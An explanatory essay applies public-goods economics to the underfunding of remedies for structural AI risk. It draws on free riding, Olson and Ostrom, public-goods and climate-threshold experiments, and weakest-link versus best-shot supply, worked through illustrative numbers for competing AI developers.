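# Why remedies for structural AI risk are undersupplied: public goods, free riding and collective action

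## Structural AI risk and the idea of a public good

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's failure. For example, every developer in a race may shorten its safety testing because its rivals have done so. Although no company wants a disaster, none can remove the danger by changing only its own conduct. Structural remedies are any measures that lower this kind of risk, including published safety research, common standards, limits on the pace of development, emergency response capacity, and help for societies that have to adapt.

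These remedies benefit many people who don't pay for them. A company that develops and publishes a test for dangerous models, for example, bears the whole cost, while its competitors and people in other countries get much of the benefit. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Researchers in AI governance, who study how laws and institutions could steer the technology, use this idea to explain why companies and governments may do less about structural risk than nearly all of them would like.

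### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left out a great deal. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for instance to run phishing attacks with synthetic voices. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and so to remedies for that step alone, such as punishing the culprit or training engineers to be more careful.

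Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. According to a prominent but still debated account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

A counterfactual test separates structural causes of risk from misuse and accidents. If the malicious user had different motives, or the engineer were more competent, misuse or an accident would be less likely. When the cause is structural, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

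Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of influence. First, AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a surprise attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were wholly defensive. Any war that followed might not involve AI. They offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

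The environment can also shape how people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends the point to whole organisations, arguing that AI companies may complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. That argument relies on an analogy with three earlier technological disasters,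 so it is more speculative than the findings about the Uber crash.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) distinguishes causes of structural AI risk that lie in social structures, causes that lie in AI systems, and feedback loops in which the two make each other worse.

### A harm without an author

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest example of such a loop. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need humans. In the United States, payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending around 70 per cent. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them tolerably content. Elections and boycotts also give people influence, but much of their influence comes from this dependence, which is easy to overlook because every society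 so far has had it.

Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than staff at choosing suppliers, setting prices and approving investments. One firm hands these decisions to them, and its costs fall. A competitor that requires a human check at every step is slower and more expensive. It loses customers until it either delegates too or closes, even though every manager at both firms has acted sensibly.

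Across the whole economy, however, wages shrink, and so does the spending through which households steer production. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on work. That gives them less reason to answer to citizens, as often happens in governments with large oil revenues. Companies that have gained from the change use their wealth to lobby against rules that would slow it. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable but have less say over institutions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

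Structural AI risk is hard to fix at any single point. If engineers made one firm's AI do exactly what its owner asked, the owner would still ask for lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can continue while every system faithfully follows its operators' goals. A firm that kept its staff in charge would lose its market to competitors. A country that restricted delegation to AI would give up some growth, and the strongest economies might end up in the states whose citizens had the least influence. A remedy has to reach most firms, and probably most large economies, before it changes the result.

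This argument is a forecast, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks it leaves out too much of society. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that checks it, so they portray a slide into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to mobilise, to fight over the technology and sometimes to reverse its spread. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that pressure in one part of society spills into the others. Economic power, for instance, weakens the political means of resisting it. Neither side yet has the evidence to settle the matter. Jedlička's criticism weakens the forecast more than its use as an example here, because opposition takes time and money, and a successful campaign would also protect people who had not contributed to it. Opposition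 therefore raises the same open question of whether enough people would contribute.

### The objection that the label is vague

Some people who work on AI risk doubt that "structural" has a definite meaning. The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone helped to write, drew on the 2019 essay to explain the term. Its main author later conceded in the comments that when things go wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. One could call a case structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The Uber crash, for example, is hard to classify because the engineers made a poor decision and also had bad incentives.

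Calling a risk structural may also obscure who is to blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is structural, like climate change, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that the word could mislead in this way, but he thought "accident" misled people more, because they conclude that developers need only take more care and overlook the incentives to take less. Whatever the risk is called, it is hard to decide who should answer for a harm with many contributors, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "accountability diffusion" among the consequences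 of having many AI systems interact.

The most convincing reply to the charge of vagueness is to stop treating structural risk as a tidy category. The *Clarifications* post treats structure as a perspective on any risk. On that view, it makes sense to ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, similarly groups risks by the kind of mitigation that works and accepts that the groups overlap. It defines structural risks as those that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with its developers' intentions) or one system's safety controls. The label therefore identifies causes that a certain kind of remedy can address,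 and a single event may have causes of several kinds.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as a category but leave them out of their plan, because the paper is about technical work and these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone. That choice is reasonable for one company, but if every company makes it, someone else has to address these risks.

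### Four kinds of good

A remedy for structural AI risk might have no supplier even when many would gain from it. To explain such cases, economists start from two properties of a good. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out those who do not pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use these properties to distinguish four kinds of good and give an international example of each.

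| | Suppliers can keep non-payers out | Suppliers cannot keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **One party's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Markets handle private goods fairly well, and the supplier of a club good can charge for membership. Common goods such as fish stocks tend to be overused, because each fleet has a reason to catch what the others would otherwise take, whereas public goods tend to be undersupplied.

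Behind both troubles lies an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides on it. The firm that delegates to AI keeps the savings, while the loss of human influence falls on everybody. With a published safety test, the developer pays and others gain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts see a similar gap across AI risks generally, between those most exposed to the risks and those most responsible for addressing them. They asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing those of their peers. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for acting. It also rated competition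 between developers or states as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous capabilities. On average, the specialists estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that such competition would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, within five years if current practices continue. This estimate summarises opinion rather than observed frequencies, and its confidence interval runs from 12 to nearly 22 per cent.

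Free riding means enjoying a good that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. A company may spend less on safety research because it expects to read its competitors' results, and a state may reason the same way about its neighbours. A simple model shows how far total spending then falls short. A collective action problem is any situation in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint action would. Free riding is one cause, but there are others. The manager who delegates to AI to survive is avoiding a loss that caution would bring, rather than benefiting from anyone's contribution, and may sincerely wish that everyone would slow down.

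The idea of a public good fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Blomquist and colleagues separate the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the means of producing it. Computing power and specialist staff are rivalrous and excludable, and a state may keep its testing tools secret to preserve a technological lead. But people who paid for none of these resources still benefit from the reduction in risk.

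### Five structural remedies

Shared safety knowledge comes closest to the textbook public good. Interpretability research, for example, helps people understand what happens inside a model. AI researchers have usually posted such work openly, and one laboratory's use of a method does not stop another from using it.

Common minimum standards are rules that apply to all competitors at once. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions. If regulators enforced such a law everywhere, the cautious manager in their scenario could keep people in charge without losing customers to a less cautious firm.

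Restraint in pace means that rivals each refrain from something they could do. Developers might agree, for instance, to delay more capable models until safety tests catch up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, as evidence that even hostile states can manage restraint for a time. Restraint is difficult for one state alone, as a remark they quote from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, shows. He thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their machine speed left it at a disadvantage.

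Response capacity is the ability to contain harm once a threat has appeared. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, before attackers using AI can exploit them. A power grid that withstands an attack protects every household on it, regardless of who paid for the repair.

The remaining remedy is to help society adapt. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work against a gradual loss of control consists of managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue to fund payments to people and subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect this tax, like other measures that limit AI's influence, to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more profit such a measure sacrifices, the stronger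 the incentive to get round it, and it would achieve much less if only a few countries adopted it.

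## How free riding leaves a shared safeguard underfunded

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard test for how much of a public good a society should buy in 1954, in an article that filled only two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, points out. Since a unit of a public good serves everybody at once, its value is the sum of what it brings to each person. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep buying until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what each would gain from one more unit) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs):

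MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

People who pay voluntarily have no reason to add up everyone's benefits, so each stops paying when their own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MBᵢ = MC). Free riding leaves a public good underfunded by the difference between this level of funding and the level at which everyone's combined marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

### Five developers and everyone else

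Suppose five AI developers can each buy units of a shared safeguard, such as published tests for dangerous capabilities, at a cost of 1 per unit. If they buy G units in total, each developer values that total at 10·ln(1+G), regardless of who paid, where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal benefit to each developer is 10/(1+G), so each further unit is worth less than the one before.

A developer that considers only its own benefit stops buying when 10/(1+G) = 1, which gives G = 9. Once there are nine units, no matter who bought them, the benefit of another to any single developer is less than its cost. If the five developers add up their benefits, they stop when 50/(1+G) = 1, which gives G = 49.

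All five developers would gain from an agreement to supply 49 units and share the cost equally. Each would pay 9.8 and come out 29.3 ahead, compared with 21.2 if they split the cost of the nine units they would supply voluntarily. But a developer that signs the agreement and then pays nothing does better still. The other four supply 39.2 units, which are worth 36.9 to it, so it ends up 7.6 better off than if it had kept its word, while each of the others loses 2.2. If all five reason this way, the total falls back to nine units, although all of them would prefer the agreement.

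The safeguard also protects users, bystanders and people in other countries. Suppose these outsiders together value it at 450·ln(1+G). Samuelson's condition then becomes 500/(1+G) = 1, and the best total for society is 499. The table shows, in rounded figures, what each total is worth if the developers pay for all of it.

| Whose benefits count | Units | Developers' net gain | Outsiders' gain | Gain to everyone |
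|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 9 | 106 | 1,036 | 1,142 |
| All five developers' | 49 | 147 | 1,760 | 1,907 |
| Everyone's | 499 | −188 | 2,797 | 2,608 |

Even full cooperation among the five developers therefore supplies only about a tenth of the units that would be best for everyone. Because the early units matter most, moving from 9 units to 49 still secures about half of the gain available from moving from 9 to 499. But a pact among the developers alone will not go much further, since paying for all 499 units would leave them worse off than having no safeguard at all. Outsiders would have to pay part of the bill or compel the developers to pay it.

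These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that outsiders pay nothing, though in practice customers pay more for products they trust. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one language model provider sells to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider can still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Prices can therefore narrow the shortfall, but people who buy nothing from AI companies cannot use prices to reward them for safety.

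### Olson on the size of groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed many political scientists' assumption that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it. He argued that larger groups do worse because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit, a single contribution is harder to notice, and organising costs more. The example illustrates the effect of smaller shares. Two developers with the same valuations would voluntarily supply 9 units when 19 would be best for them, and twenty would still supply only 9 when 199 would be best. Other assumptions give other results, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe the early literature on numbers and efficiency as inconclusive.

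Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone. The five developers qualify, because each would rather buy nine units alone than have none. Privilege ensures some supply but not enough, even when one developer has much more at stake. If one valued the safeguard at 60·ln(1+G), it would buy 59 units and the other four would pay nothing, leaving the group short of its joint optimum of 99. Olson noticed that the largest member of such a group tends to pay for the smaller ones. Faias and colleagues report a more extreme result, derived by James Andreoni in 1988, that only the richest member gives anything when there are very many potential contributors.

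Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own reasons, and other countries would benefit without contributing. They add that great powers acting separately might provoke each other into racing, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Olson thought larger groups usually needed selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. A medical association, for example, lobbies for every doctor but offers its journal and help with malpractice claims only to members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a possible counterpart for AI. If a law required developers to buy liability insurance from a mutual insurer they jointly owned, their premiums could also fund joint safety research. Everyone could use the research, but only developers who paid premiums would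 be insured. The scheme depends on a government being willing to pass the law.

### When a government buys some of the good

A government that buys more units may not narrow the gap at all, as Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986. Suppose the government collects a tax of 1 from each of the five developers and buys five units with the money. The developers want nine units in total and now have five, so they cut their own purchases from nine to four, and the total stays at nine. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) write in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* that taxes on givers "completely crowd out private contributions".

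According to Faias and colleagues, the result holds only if the tax falls on people who already contribute and leaves all of them still contributing. A tax on non-contributors generally raises the total. The five developers are an exception, because they want nine units however rich they are and would cut their purchases by as much as the government bought, whoever paid the tax. A large enough programme also raises the total. The lecture slides *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) explain that government supply starts to add to the total once it has driven private contributions to zero. If the government bought 30 units, the developers would buy none, and the total would be 30 rather than 39.

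The slides also describe two kinds of giver who do not cut back one for one. Some enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow, and others get more from their own contribution than from anyone else's. AI developers often fit the second description, because their safety research suits their own models and improves their reputation. Public money for AI safety would therefore probably displace only some company spending, and the theorem cannot predict how much.

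A government or another contributor can subsidise units instead of buying them. If a matching scheme paid 80 per cent of the cost of each unit, a developer would keep buying until its own benefit from another unit fell to 0.2, which would happen at a total of 49. At 98 per cent, the total would reach 499. Faias and colleagues describe a proof by Varian that two contributors can reach an efficient total if each subsidises the other's purchases at the right rate. But choosing the rate requires knowing how much the good is worth to each contributor, and contributors have a reason to understate it.

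### Who pays for enforcement

An agreement to supply 49 units needs someone to check that members pay and to act when they don't. Suppose an inspection costs 3 and makes a cheating developer resume its payments. Each of the other four would gain 2.2 from the inspection, less than it costs, although together they would gain 8.7. Each would rather another developer paid for it. Enforcement is itself a public good, and economists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order free-rider problem. Outsiders would gain about 98 from the same inspection, which is a good reason for governments to take on enforcement.

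In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a 1999 working paper published as an article in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish free riders when they had nothing to gain from it. They had 112 students play for money in anonymous groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. In half of the rounds, players then saw what the others had given and could assign penalty points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

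The penalty option raised contributions sharply, though it would have made no difference among purely selfish players, who would never punish. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, average contributions in the last round were 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. In that round, 82.5 per cent of players contributed all their tokens when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. In groups reshuffled every round, average contributions in the last round were 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Players who gave far less than the others were punished most, and separate questionnaires suggested that anger was a large part of the reason.

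Groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less in the first round than groups that could not. Stable groups with punishment earned more than those without it from the fourth round, but reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to do so. The gain came only after players had shown that they would carry out the threat to punish.

Without punishment, contributions usually decline, and this can happen even if most people aren't selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute but want to give slightly less than others do, which keeps pulling the average down.

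### Commons that their users govern

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for people who had solved such problems outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for decades or centuries without private ownership or direct state control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to graze more cows on the common alp than they could feed over the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones.

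Enforcement at Alanya took very little effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there anyway and had a strong reason to object to an intruder. Ostrom's answer to the second-order problem was often that users had arranged their rules so that they monitored each other in the course of protecting their own interests.

She found that the lasting systems shared several conditions. The resource had clear boundaries, and it was clear who could use it. The rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Monitors were users or answered to them, penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and disputes could be settled cheaply. Governments left users free to make their own rules, and large systems were built up from smaller ones. Where such conditions were missing, users often failed to manage the resource. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, the fishers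 never agreed on workable limits as the fleet grew and its members' interests diverged.

Ostrom's cases show that the problem Olson described is not inevitable. But they involved local communities sharing resources such as fish and water, and most members expected to depend on the same resource for the rest of their lives. An intruder also took something from an identifiable neighbour, whereas a developer that skimps on shared safety research takes nothing that a rival would immediately miss.

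### Whether a handful of developers is few enough

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they watch each other closely, so repeated dealings might protect an agreement that would collapse if they dealt with each other only once. Suppose the five developers renew their pact every quarter and return permanently to the voluntary nine units if anyone cheats. A developer that cheats gains 7.6 in the first quarter and loses 8.1 in every later one. Cheating is worthwhile only if the developer gives the next quarter less than about 49 per cent of the weight of the present one, and most businesses give it more.

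Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for a year, a developer will cooperate only if it gives each coming quarter at least 83 per cent of the weight of the one before. A company that saw a one-in-five chance each quarter of the race ending for good would fall below that threshold and cheat. Having fewer developers does not by itself make cooperation easier. With twenty developers and instant detection, the required weight is only 32 per cent, because each has more to lose if the pact collapses. But cheating is harder to spot among twenty, and the other nineteen are unlikely to abandon a valuable pact over one offender.

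Frontier developers meet few of Ostrom's conditions. New companies can enter, and outsiders cannot easily see what a laboratory spends on safety or what it is training. Companies cannot fine each other, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree on limits. Their leaders may nonetheless want an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. But the five developers also had a shared wish, and it was not enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. Cooperation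 is probably easier to start when there are few developers, but they would also need some way to verify what the others do.

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum doubt that government regulation, private markets or self-organisation by the people concerned can alone handle every collective action problem in AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarises their 2021 review in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*.

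### Paying to avert a shared loss

In Fehr and Gächter's game, contributions produced a gain. Many structural remedies are meant to prevent a disaster, and fear of a shared loss might deter free riding. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in a 2008 experiment on simulated climate change. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it missed the target, each player lost that money with a known probability.

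When that probability was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. At the lowest risk, someone who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep €36, so those groups' failure is unsurprising. The results at 90 per cent are more worrying, because half of the groups still missed the target even though paying nothing in a failing group left an expected €4.

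Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much people contribute when nobody knows how much is needed to avoid a shared loss. They assigned 400 students to groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

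With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, and groups bought about 77 chips on average after pledging about 158. None of the twenty groups that faced an uncertain threshold avoided the loss, whether or not its size was also uncertain.

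The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who withholds one chip brings on the disaster, saving €1 but losing €15. When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip within the range of possible thresholds lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the 5 cents each receives for every chip bought. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain 20 cents, while the ten players together gain €2. Uncertainty thus restores the gap between Samuelson's condition and the voluntary one.

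By the same arithmetic, buying the last chip would be worthwhile for a single player only if the uncertain range were narrower than about 16 chips. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, confirmed that behaviour changes sharply around the dividing line where theory predicts that cooperation will fail. People still contribute more when they know that a threshold exists somewhere than when there is none, according to the review of the evidence in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

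*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies these findings to AI companies, which disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how the others would respond to it. The comparison is apt, but Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, and Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for location. Their result implies that companies need not agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but would need to know fairly precisely which step would cause it, which is harder. Companies can agree on a limit of their own, but it would not restrain them in the same way, since everyone knows that going slightly past it need not cause a disaster.

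### From students to companies and states

Experiments like these isolate causes well. Fehr and Gächter's students changed their contributions as soon as the punishment option was added or removed, while almost nothing else about the game changed. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups facing uncertainty understood the rules and could communicate but still failed, so failures of this kind are hard to blame only on ignorance or a lack of dialogue. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, found that communication encouraged cooperative players to persist after a poor start but did not sway determined free riders.

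The percentages do not carry over to companies. An angry student can spend a few tokens on punishment at once, whereas a chief executive has to justify the expense to a board. The experimenters also supplied things that companies and states would have to build, such as accurate reports of what everyone had contributed and penalties that nobody could evade or retaliate against within the round. Players had equal resources, no newcomers arrived, and no one could win a market by contributing less. In these respects, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it is in the AI industry. However, companies can sign contracts, hire inspectors and ask for legislation, which the students could not.

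The experimenters also told players the odds, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports conflicting evidence on whether cooperation is worse when the odds are unknown. Climate negotiations have followed the same pattern as the threshold experiments, which is the best reason to take those experiments seriously outside the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries agreed on a target of 2°C and then pledged less than it required.

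### A model of AI researchers

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, used a model of this kind to study when AI researchers would follow ethical guidelines. One survey had counted 84 sets of AI principles, almost none of which came with a means of enforcement. They argue that advice on taking principles more seriously does not help, because nobody enforces that advice either.

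The model divides 100 researchers into groups. Each researcher either follows a norm, which requires some sacrifice, or ignores it. Unless enough members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have, including those who complied. Researchers then tend to copy others who are doing better, though they sometimes choose at random. Cooperation is most common when it requires little sacrifice, when researchers think failure is likely and serious, and when groups are small.

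Group size matters because it affects the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome. Suppose compliance uses a tenth of a researcher's resources, failure destroys half of them on average, and at least half of the group must comply to prevent failure. Complying is then worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome. When half of all researchers comply, that chance is about 38 per cent in a group of four, but just under 18 per cent in a group of twenty.

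LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that guidelines should require little at first and should target laboratories or professional bodies rather than the whole world. This is sensible advice for norms whose benefits stay inside the group, such as careful record-keeping. It is much less useful for structural risk. In the model, a group that cooperates is safe whatever other groups do, but a laboratory whose staff all follow a safety norm is still exposed to the systems its competitors release. If the loss fell on all 100 researchers together, dividing them into small groups would not make any one person's choice more likely to determine the outcome.

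LaCroix and Mohseni also applied the model to the AI ethics recommendations that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, was then drafting. They treated a state's decision to adopt the text as cooperation and expected that a large, central agreement would struggle. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. This does not refute the model, in which a lower cost makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. They also assumed that anyone who agrees to cooperate does so, but a state can adopt a recommendation without changing what its companies do.

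## How individual efforts combine: summation, weakest-link and best-shot remedies

The supply structure of a good is the rule by which individual efforts combine into the total. In the example of the five developers, every unit of the safeguard counted equally, no matter who bought it. Many remedies work differently. Better security at the best-guarded company protects nobody if criminals can steal a dangerous model from whichever company guards it worst. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, weaker attempts by nine others add little.

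In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for how individual efforts combine. Under summation the total is the sum of all efforts, under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest effort, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on all the work its builders put in, or only on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

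Suppose three developers make efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

| Rule | Formula | Total supply | Whose extra unit raises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summation** | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | Anyone's |
| **Weakest-link** | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | Only that of the developer at 2 |
| **Best-shot** | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | Only that of the developer at 8 |

If the developer at 5 units adds a sixth, the outcome changes only under summation. Under the best-shot rule, the developer would have to reach 9 units before anyone benefited.

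### What each rule leads developers to supply

Under the summation rule, the five developers' contributions added up to a total of G units, which each developer valued at 10·ln(1+G). They stopped at a total of nine units, although 49 would have been best for them as a group.

Under the weakest-link rule, G is the smallest amount that any developer buys. No developer gains by buying more than the lowest of the others. If all buy the same amount, up to nine units, none gains by buying less, because that would reduce the supply it benefits from. Any matching level from zero to nine is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no developer would do better by changing only its own choice. At nine units each, each of the five gains 14, and no higher common level would give them more. At zero they gain nothing. Free riding disappears, but the group can get stuck at a low level because each member expects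 the others to stay there.

Under the best-shot rule, one developer buys nine units and the others buy none. The buyer has a net gain of 14 and each of the others gains 23, so every developer would rather wait for someone else to buy. If two buy at the same time, one has wasted its money. The group would be best off if a single developer bought 49 units, but no developer would buy that many for its own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people who took turns contributing. As predicted, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

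The weakest-link result is less reassuring when developers value the safeguard differently. If one of the five valued it at only 4·ln(1+G), that developer would stop at three units, and the others would have no reason to go further. The best common level for the group would be 7.8 units. Moving there would leave the reluctant developer 1.6 worse off and each of the others 3.1 better off, so the others would gain by paying it to keep up.

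Such payments are hard to collect even when the return far exceeds the cost. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of smallpox in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The disease could return from any country that still had it, so eradication depended on the weakest links, including poor countries that couldn't eliminate it without help. Eradication cost about 100 million dollars in outside help and saved the world about 1.35 billion dollars a year. But that help was itself a public good, and voluntary contributions only trickled in, partly because each donor hoped that others would pay.

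Varian shows that supply tends to rise with the number of developers under summation, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds safety work very cheap. Supply tends to fall under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is also more likely to include one that finds the work very expensive. When developers act in turn and can see earlier choices, a weakest-link group settles at the highest level that all its members will support, because the first developer knows that the rest will follow. Under summation, the first developer can do little and leave the work to others. A public commitment by a leading company is therefore more promising for a shared minimum standard than for a shared research fund.

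### When risks multiply

Few real cases fit the weakest-link or best-shot model exactly. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum as the limits of a wider range. This range includes "weaker-link" goods, where small efforts matter most but larger ones still count.

The chance of getting through a dangerous period without a disaster works this way. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. With twenty developers it would be 33 per cent. Each developer might defend a 2 per cent risk as small, but the combined risk becomes alarming when enough developers accept it.

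When the individual risks are small and similar, the overall risk is close to their sum, so everyone's effort counts about equally. If five of the ten halved their risk, the overall risk would fall from 18 to 14 per cent, and if all ten did, it would fall below 10 per cent.

One reckless developer makes the problem look much more like a weakest link. If its risk is 20 per cent while the other nine stay at 2 per cent each, the overall chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent. Halving the reckless developer's risk would lower this to 25 per cent. Halving the risk of all nine careful developers instead would lower it only to 27 per cent, and even eliminating their risk would leave it at 20 per cent.

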